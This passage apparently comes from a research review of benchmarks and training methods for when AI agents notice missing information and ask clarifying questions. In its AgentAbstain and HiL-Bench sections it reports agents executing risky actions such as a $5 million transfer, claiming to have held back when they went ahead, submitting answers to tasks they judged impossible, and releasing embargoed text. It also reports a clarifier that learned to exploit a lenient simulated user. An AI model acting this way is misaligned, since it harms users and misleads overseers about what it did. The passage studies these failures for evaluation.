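*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested language models on a very easy version of the problem. Each model received a document and a copy with some parts removed, and had to list what was missing. An ordinary file-comparison program can do this, but the models did poorly. Many of those that reason before answering produced reasoning more than three times as long as the document.

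The likely cause is that these models work out each answer by giving weight to pieces of the text, and a deletion leaves no piece to weigh. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever something was missing, the models recovered much of the loss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that check clinical notes. A panel that reviewed suspected errors in the notes upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses but only 6.1% of the omissions.

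Placeholders don't help in practice, because anyone who knew where to put one would already know about the gap. An automated search for better checking instructions produced a more useful remedy, which is to have the model go through a list of what a note should contain. The fields of a handoff template work the same way.

An agent also rarely has a complete original to compare with its record. *AbsenceBench* warns that a model could solve the test and still miss subtler omissions, such as missing evidence that an argument needs.

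### Knowing when to stop

*AgentAbstain*, the source of the earlier example of an instruction without a sender's name, tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but not the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two sources that disagree. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

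Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have. They did worst when two sources conflicted (28% of pairs) and best when they lacked a tool they needed (67%). The scores in the published table average about 51% for missing details. The researchers ran each task once, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5.5.

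These models refused or asked in 63.0% of the faulty tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and in 62.0% of those that only called for a report. Under the rule for asking, the difference should have been larger, because a mistake in the first kind of task would do more harm.

Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of the faulty tasks, the agent went ahead but told the user it had held back. Three models ordered a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

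The scoring gives a refusal and a clarifying question equal credit, so it cannot show whether an agent would have obtained the missing fact. Also, an attentive reader can see the faults in the instruction or in a tool's output.

### Gaps that surface during the work

HiL-Bench, which includes the task with the undefined term "quick pit stops", scores both the agent's questions and its results. Trinh and colleagues planted 1,131 gaps in 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Missing information makes up 42% of the gaps, ambiguous wording 36% and contradictions 22%. Most tasks have three to five gaps, and the agent must resolve all of them to solve the task. The agent can question a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the missing fact if the question targets a planted gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

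Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks so that guessing would usually fail. They rejected any gap that an experienced programmer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after an error. They also kept a task only if their screening models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking. The results therefore show what happens when a guess is almost certain to be wrong, which is not true of most omissions at work.

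Two measures describe the questions:

- Question precision is the number of questions that target a real gap, divided by all the questions the agent asks.
- Gap recall is the number of gaps that the questions resolve, divided by all the gaps in the task.

Trinh and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean, which they call Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that asks five questions and resolves three gaps scores 60% on all three measures.

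For a given number of resolved gaps, one more useless question lowers Ask-F1 exactly as much as one more unresolved gap. Under the rule c < pqL, the two errors can have very different weights, since a needless question might take a minute of the surgeon's time, while failing to ask a necessary one might lead to the patient's death. Ask-F1 therefore measures how well an agent's questions target the gaps, but not whether they were worth asking.

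In the results below, an agent solved a task if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Solved when told everything | Solved when it had to ask | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
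| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models could do most of the work once they had the facts, so the missing information explains most of the failures. But the fall in solved tasks makes their questioning look worse than it was, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently of the others, would resolve all four only 41% of the time. Gap recall is a fairer measure, and by it Claude and Gemini found about three-fifths of the gaps in the database tasks.

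Both found far fewer of the gaps in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fall back on common engineering practice because they know it so well, whereas a database uses terms specific to one business, which are harder to guess and so easier to recognise as undefined. This explanation doesn't fit the two GPT models, which found slightly more of the gaps in the programming tasks.

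Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the descriptions of the database tasks and question the simulated colleague, but gave it no access to the databases. Its gap recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because the description often contained both conflicting statements. An operator who asks for questions right after giving the agent a brief will therefore hear about few of the gaps, so the agent should be able to ask again later.

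### What newer models score

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues) reported that the best agents scored around 30% when they had to ask questions. In early December, the highest scores on the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues keep were 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.3 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 76.0 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3.

These numbers are unlabeled in the ranking, but they are probably percentages of tasks solved, because the older GPT models have almost the same scores in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scores 38 in the ranking and 24 in the paper, so something in the set-up has probably changed, and it is safer to compare scores within the ranking. Claude's score in the ranking doubled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2.

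Capable models still perform worse when facts are missing. Scale Labs, which hosts the ranking, lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on a newer set of fully specified programming tasks. The same model scores 57 on HiL-Bench. The tasks and the surrounding software differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference in scores.

### What a hidden fact is worth

A reader can notice an undefined word like "quick", but the records in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks by Tang and colleagues, usually look complete. For example, they may give an outdated deadline for a vehicle's return. Of the 235 hidden facts, 48% change a number in the records, 25% add a missing rule, 18% make something unavailable and 9% change what the plan should achieve.

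The agent starts with a short request and the records, and it can use a program that finds the best plan for any problem the agent writes down. An operator knows the hidden facts and answers up to 15 messages. The agent knows that its first plan will count, so it has good reason to ask before it plans. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it twice.

Tang and colleagues score each plan by its loss. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan under the true conditions, up to a maximum of 1. They then use a measure called minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, to work out what each hidden fact is worth:

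regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact does not hold, loss if it does)

Suppose a van has to be back by 11:40 according to the records, and the shortest route that meets this limit is 100 km. The operator knows that the van has to be back by 10:00, and the shortest route that manages this is 120 km. An agent that does not ask has to choose a route without knowing which limit applies:

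| Route | Loss if the limit is 11:40 | Loss if the limit is 10:00 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 km | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If no other route does better, the longer route is the safest choice, and the regret is 0.2. When the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

This method avoids the hardest term in the rule for asking, the probability p that a decisive fact is missing. As a result, it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. This does little harm in the benchmark, because every hidden fact is true, but an agent that used the same measure at work could waste questions on things that almost never happen.

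Bad news can also be useless to the agent if it doesn't change the best decision. In one task, a factory blends candy from ingredients whose prices have changed. The highest possible profit at the true prices is $2,800. It would have been $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup had stayed as recorded, but the same blend is best at either price, so the agent cannot avoid that loss by asking. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it results in a regret of 0.093.

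Another task concerns a dial-a-ride service, which takes passengers from door to door in two vehicles. The operator asks for the shortest total distance and holds five facts that are not in the records. Three of them show how the value of a question can depend on what the agent already knows:

| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
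| Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

The return time of vehicle 1 matters a great deal at the start but hardly at all once the agent has learned everything else. The limit on ride length changes the plan only in combination with the other facts. An agent therefore cannot rank its questions once and work down the list. It has to plan again after each answer and check which remaining assumptions could change the new plan if they are wrong.

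Tang and colleagues call Vehicle 2's return time a twin, a fact that has the same form as a decisive one but never changes the best plan. The 43 tasks have 131 decisive facts and 95 twins. An agent that asks about everything will learn both at the same rate, whereas one that thinks about its plan should learn a larger share of the decisive facts than of the twins. It could identify the decisive facts without inside knowledge by changing a return time in its own calculation and checking whether the best route changes.

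### Unworkable first plans

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator that they had adjusted to reply as people do. The last two columns show how many facts each model had learned before its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Last plan unworkable | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
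| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the same models received every hidden fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable. With all the facts, they made almost no mistakes on the easy and medium tasks, so nearly all their losses on those tasks when facts were hidden came from not finding them out. Some of the largest tasks were too hard for some models even with all the facts.

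The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the decisive facts and 32–41% of the twins. This slight preference for decisive facts is uncertain, because with 43 tasks and one run of each, the margins of error for the two shares overlap. The preference disappeared on 17 of the largest tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins.

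*FDE-Bench* (2026), which gives agents vague business requests, reports similar results. In a small test on five cases, agents asked something in 80–100% of runs when asking was optional. When required to ask, they asked 1.4 to 3.0 times as many questions, but the extra questions were less useful than those they asked voluntarily.

The operator's rejections helped more than the agents' questions did. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. The other three models' average losses started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45. This supports showing people a draft and letting them object, as long as somebody reviews the draft before the agent acts on it.

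Success on HiL-Bench did not carry over to these tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 56 on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, where solving a task almost always requires finding every gap in it. The most likely reason is that the gaps are of a different kind. A programmer who has to write code for "quick" needs a number and doesn't have one, but a planner whose records list a return time of 11:40 can finish the plan without noticing that anything is missing. If this is the reason, the rising scores on HiL-Bench are weak evidence of how well agents detect unmarked gaps.

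### Failing to notice, failing to ask, asking too broadly

Agents that reach the same wrong result may have gone wrong at different points. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 records of failed HiL-Bench runs and found three patterns.

The GPT models rarely noticed a gap. They asked one or two questions per task, about half of them on target, and otherwise worked confidently from false beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column called "economic_resilience" to answer a question about stable economic conditions, even though it had read that the column did not exist. Giving these models a colleague to ask barely changed the pattern of their failures. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also found that models often asked nothing. In 100 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude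 Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and carried on regardless. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer. Trinh and colleagues report this for nine of the 20 database runs (45%) in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, which is a small sample. *AgentAbstain* has stronger evidence of the same pattern across many models. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the work, the sign was in a tool's output before the agent went ahead. GPT-5.4 repeated the label "Confidential – Embargoed" before it produced the protected text. In the other cases, nobody can tell whether the model noticed the warning or only had it in its context.

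Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too broadly on the database tasks. It averaged 6.6 questions for about four gaps, and only 36% of the questions were relevant. It found nearly as many gaps as Claude but took up more of other people's time.

Each pattern needs a different remedy. Teaching an agent to ask better questions won't help if it sees no reason to ask, and an agent that notices a gap but continues anyway needs a rule that makes it stop. Trinh and colleagues did improve both precision and recall in a smaller model by training it with a reward based on these measures.

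The researchers describe the patterns as stable traits of each family of models, but their table only partly supports this. Half of Claude's questions were on target in the database tasks but only a quarter in the programming tasks, where Claude was the model that asked too broadly. The sorting also depended on one language model's judgement. Its results were closely consistent when it was run again, and the researchers checked samples by hand, but they give no figure for how often people agreed with it.

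### Who plays the operator

Benchmarks require thousands of answers to agents' questions, so researchers usually have a language model play the operator who answers them. Tang and colleagues tested how well this simulated operator substitutes for a person. They had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. Each person could see the hidden facts and whether a plan would work under the true conditions.

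The people wrote 321 replies, which were about a third shorter than those of an ordinary simulated operator. The two differed most after a wrong plan, when people left out the correcting fact in 43% of replies, compared with 7% for the simulated operator, and often said only that the plan was wrong. An agent tested with the simulated operator can recover from a bad plan without asking anything, and its developers may not discover this until it works with people.

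Although the simulated operator was easier in other respects, the agent's first plan was unworkable more often with it (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions). People mentioned slightly more facts per reply, which may have helped the agent early on. After revisions, the rates were almost the same, at 6.1% with the simulated operator and 7.6% with people.

Tang and colleagues then built a second simulated operator, which copies how often people reject a plan, hint at the problem or state the correcting fact. It left out that fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan, and over 11 measures of style and content it was about twice as close to people as the ordinary one. It also made mistakes. For example, when asked about one person's availability, it mentioned a football match but not that the person would be away. Individual scores varied with the simulated operator used, but with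 both, the agent did far worse when it had to ask than when it had all the information.

Other benchmarks use operators who are even more helpful than the ordinary one. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests assistants on 100 office tasks in which a simulated user has needs that they don't mention at first. GPT-5.4 acted on or asked about 67.0% of these needs unprompted, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 65.5%. If the agent does neither, the simulated user supplies the information anyway. This keeps the work moving and lets the researchers score initiative separately from results. It also removes the main danger of an unasked question, because the simulated user always realises what the agent lacks, unlike the interns in Chicago and the day doctor who assigned the blood thinner.

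The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench has every answer and replies at once, however many questions it gets. In a check against human judgement, it recognised 91% of the questions that deserved an answer. By contrast, clinicians in the trial of problem-list alerts acted on 22% of the suggestions they saw. An agent that learned when to ask by practising on the HiL-Bench colleague would overestimate q, the chance that a question obtains the missing fact, and would ask busy people too often.

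Neither HiL-Bench nor Ask2Decide tests open-ended questions fairly. In Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues have the operators answer only questions about specific objects, since "any other constraints?" would otherwise bring out every hidden fact at once. HiL-Bench treats very broad questions as irrelevant and lets a question that covers two gaps resolve only one. These rules stop agents from cheating the test, but they also penalise open-ended questions, which can work well between people, as when a nurse or doctor asks whether there is anybody on the list to worry about.

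### Planted gaps

These experiments cannot show how often real records lack a decisive fact, because researchers planted the gaps. Every task in HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide has several gaps, and half the tasks in *AgentAbstain* have a fault. In *HiL-Bench*, a short article about the benchmark, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call confident guessing "a dominant failure mode in production agent deployments". The benchmark shows that agents guess when a fact is missing, but measuring how much this matters in deployment requires evidence from deployed agents.

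The agents also had more encouragement to ask questions than many agents get at work. In HiL-Bench, their instructions mention a knowledgeable colleague and tell them to ask about anything they cannot resolve. Agents whose instructions don't mention questions would probably ask fewer. A developer could also raise a model's scores on these tests by training it to expect gaps in every task, but the model would then ask needless questions in an office where most briefs are complete. The sound tasks in AgentAbstain guard against this, as do the twins in Ask2Decide to some extent.

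In HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide, the person the agent can ask always has the answer. That person never replies "I don't know", suggests a colleague or declines to say. The agent never has to choose whom to ask, although it would have to in the blood thinner example. These tests also can't show whether an agent would hand over a decision when it can't get an answer. *AgentAbstain* gives credit for stopping, but the run ends when the agent stops.

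The researchers also decide which questions count as relevant. In HiL-Bench, a question is relevant only if it matches a planted gap. An engineer might think it sensible to ask whether an old version of the software still has to work, but if nobody had planted that gap, the question would lower the agent's precision. Ask2Decide relies less on opinion, because a program calculates whether each fact changes the best plan. However, the program can check only the facts that Tang and colleagues wrote down, and only in tasks where it has a quantity to minimise, unlike a surgeon's decision about a bleeding wound.

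## Experiments with methods for making agents ask better questions

The simplest way to get an agent to ask questions is to tell it to. Researchers have also had agents rate how uncertain they are, and have trained models with rewards for useful questions. Nearly all the training methods require someone to know beforehand which fact is missing, and people rarely know that when the record doesn't mark the gap.

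### Telling the model to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested several sets of instructions on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model had to answer questions about tables in financial reports, and about 16% of the questions were ambiguous. One was about "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table had one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

When told to answer directly, the model never asked for clarification, and its answers scored 0.31 on average, where 1 means a perfect match with the right answer. When told to ask first, it asked every time and its score fell to 0.18. When it could choose, it scored 0.48, but it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. Its clarifying questions were often too vague to help. In the carryforward case, it asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated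 user repeated the original question, and the model gave a wrong figure.

Training on examples also failed to teach the model when to ask questions. Li and colleagues trained it to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. Its answer score rose to 0.58, but it never asked any clarifying questions itself.

Larger models respond differently to the same instructions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, the instructions warned the models that the task might lack critical information and told them to use a tool to ask for it. As reported in the previous section, GPT-5.2 then asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Without the warning, they would probably have asked less.

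### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent may be unsure because the request is incomplete or because the work is hard. If it reports only one confidence score, nobody can tell which doubt the score reflects, and only the first calls for a question to the operator. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two with instructions alone. At each step, the agent does the following:

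1. It reasons about the task.
2. It rates from 0 to 1 how incomplete the request is, and explains the rating. At 0 only one reading is possible, at 0.5 the user probably has a preference they did not state, and at 1 critical details are missing.
3. It chooses an action. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the action must be a request for clarification.
4. It rates separately how confident it is that the action will help.

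The ratings stay in the agent's history, so it can use them later. Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, removing details from half of the requests. For example, "Put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The scores below combine precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, but they measure whether the agent asked on the right tasks, not whether it asked the right question.

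| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The separate scores helped, but an agent that asked on every task would still score 0.67, because half of its questions would be justified and it would miss no gap. The share of correct decisions is a better measure, because always asking would be right only half the time. The agents decided correctly on 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks, where they did no better than chance. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, asked about complete shopping requests more often than about incomplete ones.

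The results are also sensitive to the 0.5 cut-off. With GPT-5.1 on the household tasks, raising it to 0.75 meant that the agent asked a question for only 4% of incomplete requests, down from 48%. Matsnev also reports that the extra ratings distracted the agents, citing a fall in average task success from 27.8% to 27.0% when the second score was added. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

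The method needs no training and works with any commercial model. But the agent rates only its doubt about the request. If it is told to restart the blood thinner, it could truthfully rate that doubt at 0 and never consider what is missing from the chart.

### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Deng and colleagues, whose reward for information gain came up in the section on theory, leave the agent unchanged and add a second, much smaller model, the clarifier. Each time the agent has used a tool, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's output, then writes one question for the user or answers "NO". It learned during training which questions tend to bring a gain, and does not calculate the expected gain each time and compare it with a threshold.

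The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A question's score, or reward, measures how much the user's reply helps the clarifier predict a written statement of the user's true goal. It is the increase in the average log probability that the clarifier gives to each piece of the statement after reading the reply.

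In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes and pay the difference with a gift card. When the clarifier asked whether she still wanted the grey leather pair, which she had already told it, the average fell from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of about −0.05. When it instead asked how she wanted to pay, she named the gift card, and the average rose from −3.26 to −2.62. That is a reward of about 0.65, meaning each piece of the goal became nearly twice as probable.

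Early in training, the clarifier learned to ask little besides "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" because the simulated user was so helpful that it would respond with the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues switched to a stricter simulated user, which answers such questions with "No, that's all." This stopped the clarifier from relying on that question, but it also taught it to avoid open questions, which can work well with people.

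Five agents attempted 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with and without the clarifier. Without questions, they completed 23.6% of the tasks on average. With an untrained model as the clarifier, they completed 23.0% and asked 2.6 questions per task. With the trained clarifier, they completed 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where it amounted to about three tasks in 50.

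Missing information explained few of the failures. One of the agents completed 15.4% of the tasks without questions and 18.0% when the user stated everything at the start. With the trained clarifier it completed 17.8%, so better questions could add little more.

A more serious weakness is that the clarifier asks questions only after a tool has run. In one case a customer wanted a better seat for "up to $600". The agent bought the upgrade, and the clarifier then asked whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. A hospital agent with the same design could restart the blood thinner before asking about bleeding. An operator could avoid this by running the clarifier before any action that is hard to undo, though Deng and colleagues did not test that.

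### Rewarding when to ask and how to ask

Li and colleagues trained a model to decide when to ask as well as what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, adds up three rewards:

- A score from 0 to 1 for the final answer.
- For each question, 0.3 times its information gain. This is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer given the user's reply, minus the same logarithm with the reply deleted. Gains below −0.5 count as −0.5, and gains above 2 count as 2.
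- A bonus of 0.3 for asking when the request is ambiguous. The model loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one, and gets nothing for correctly staying silent.

Take the carryforward question, with invented probabilities. Suppose that the right answer, 73,260, has a probability of 0.2 before the user says which year they mean and 0.8 afterwards. The information gain is ln(0.8) − ln(0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, and the reward for the question is 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.42. The table compares this with other things the model could do:

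| What the model does | Answer | Information gain | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| Guesses the right year without asking | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Asks for "more context", then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Guesses the wrong year without asking | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The training program compares five attempts at the same request and rescales the information gain separately, so the totals show which behaviour training favours but not exactly how strongly. The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. When Li and colleagues instead used the model being trained to evaluate its own questions, the answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.61.

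The trained 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones, but clear requests are far more common. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be needless. After the same training, another model, Gemma-2-9B, asked about 81% of the ambiguous requests and 3% of the clear ones. By the same calculation, only about 17% of its questions would be needless.

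When trained without the bonus, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. When trained without the information-gain reward instead, it still asked about 76%, but its answers after asking were worse. The model therefore learned to notice missing information mainly from the bonus, which requires someone to have labelled each request as ambiguous or clear.

The training also depends on good replies. When a weaker model played the user, it misstated what the user wanted in seven of the eight cases the researchers checked, and the trained model then asked about only 46% of the ambiguous requests. Careless answers from a hurried operator could have a similar effect on an agent that learns from them.

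### Training on planted gaps

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on the database and programming tasks in HiL-Bench. Their question score, Ask-F1, is available only at the end of a task, so they replaced it with rewards during the task. The model earns 0.3 for a question that targets a planted gap and loses 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earns the share of the gaps it found. If a task has four gaps and the model finds three of them with five questions, it earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45.

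With these numbers, finding another gap in a task with four adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward and a miss subtracts 0.1, so asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of success is above about 15%. That threshold is the same whether the task is to count pit stops or to delete a customer's data. With the values assumed earlier for the blood thinner, a question was worth asking even at a 0.5% chance of revealing a hidden fact. A reward for use in a hospital would have to increase with the harm a wrong action could do.

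The model was trained on 120 tasks of one type and then tested on 30 new ones. Its precision and recall both improved, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognising what it cannot work out alone. But it may simply have learned that every task has a few hidden gaps and that a colleague will fill them. This is true of both types of task, so either explanation could account for the transfer between them. Testing the model on tasks with nothing missing would help distinguish the two explanations.

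### Asking for what matters and what people know

A relevant question can still be useless if the answer wouldn't help or the person doesn't know it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured both problems in bug reports. They removed different kinds of information from the reports and gave 700 of the shortened versions to a coding agent. The agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

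They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success, averaged over the combinations in which it could be present or absent. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, contributed most, followed by guidance on how to fix it. Details of the software version came third, although they were missing from only 3% of a sample of poorly written reports. The order is tentative because the margins of error overlap, but it suggests that the most common gaps are not always the most useful to ask about.

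To find out what people can answer, researchers compared questions that the full report answered with questions it did not. The answerable ones tended to ask for something the person could see or copy, such as "Which Python version?" The others often asked how the program worked internally or asked for a judgement, such as "What is the optimal version?" Similarly, an agent in a hospital could ask a nurse when she last changed the dressing, which she can recall, rather than whether the clotting risk is acceptable.

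Vijayvargiya and colleagues used both findings in training CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before the coding agent starts. The training program checks each set of questions in four stages. The first three look for questions that the report already answers, stock questions that would suit any report, and questions the user could not answer. The fourth assesses how much the requested information matters. A set that fails one stage gets no reward from the later ones, so the model can't make up for redundant questions by asking them clearly.

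| Who asks | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The test had 250 reports, so the difference between GPT-5 and CLARITI is only three faults. The reduction of two questions per report is more important. Even so, only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable.

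The researchers believe that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering what the agent reads. When they trained a version without the answerability check, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults. But 34% of that version's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, and the agent fixed 29.6% with GPT-5 nano's questions, so something besides answerability must have contributed to the drop.

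Their test of answerability also works poorly for tacit knowledge. It counts a question as answerable only if the original report contained the answer, so the training discourages questions about anything the person knew but never wrote down. A question asking what the surgeon told the nurse about the wound would have counted as unanswerable.

### How long an answer stays useful

An answer's value also depends on how much work the agent has already done. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by removing a fact from each of 84 tasks and supplying it later, whether or not the agent asked. The fact arrived in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions the agent normally needed. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

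| Missing fact | Told at the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short tasks with online tools** | | | | | |
| Goal (what to produce) | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input (where the data are) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Constraint (a rule or limit) | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
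| Goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Context | 67% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 75% |

In the short tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal after a tenth of the work and much less by the middle. By then, an agent that did not know the user wanted a spreadsheet file had built most of its work around another format. Missing inputs did less damage at first, because the agent could sometimes find the right table by searching. Knowing the constraints from the start made no difference in these tasks, so the results cannot show when to ask about them. The figures for context come from very few tasks.

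In the programming tasks, learning the goal after 90% of the work was done still raised success from 46% to 71%. This contradicts the claim in the study's summary that information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never asked. Late answers probably helped because an agent can still rewrite code it has not handed over. It could not take back a dose that a patient had already received. Some programming tasks needed only one action, so the information arrived at the same moment in all five versions, which makes late answers look somewhat better than they were.

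In a separate set of office tasks, where the models could ask questions themselves, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. That is late for a question about the goal. Asking before doing anything would not work well either, because most gaps in HiL-Bench became apparent only after the agent had looked at the data. An agent could first read the material without changing anything, then ask about the goal before it starts producing work.

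### When nobody has labelled the gap

In all these experiments, someone knew what information was missing. Some methods need that knowledge to work, and others need it only for testing. The methods also differ in whether they help an agent notice a gap or only help it ask good questions about one.

| Method | What somebody must know beforehand | Helps to notice a gap | Improves the question |
|---|---|---|---|
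| Two scores (Matsnev) | Nothing, except for testing | Yes, in the request | No |
| Clarifier (Deng and colleagues) | The user's full goal | Yes, after a tool has run | Yes |
| CIGAsk (Li and colleagues) | The right answer, and whether the request is ambiguous | Yes, in the request | Yes |
| Training on HiL-Bench (Trinh and colleagues) | Every gap and its answer | Yes, in the request and the data | Yes |
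| CLARITI (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | The full report | Barely, since every report has a gap | Yes |

Researchers usually get this knowledge by deleting facts from complete material. An operator could do the same with old charts or tickets with little effort. But an agent trained this way learns to notice only when the kinds of facts that people normally write down are missing. It gets no practice with facts that were never recorded, because they can't be deleted from the material.

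Li and colleagues suggest a method that needs no labels, but they have not tested it. The model would answer the same request several times, and if the answers differed in meaning, the program would treat the request as ambiguous. This should work for the carryforward question, where some answers would give the figure for 2018 and others the figure for 2019. It would fail for the blood thinner, because the chart contains no reason to hesitate. The agent could answer ten times that it should restart the drug, and the program would then treat the request as clear.

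Corrections from staff are another possible source of labels. When a surgeon cancels an agent's order and explains why, the hospital learns that a fact was missing and what it was. But these labels cover only the mistakes somebody noticed, and an agent trained on them would learn little about the rest.

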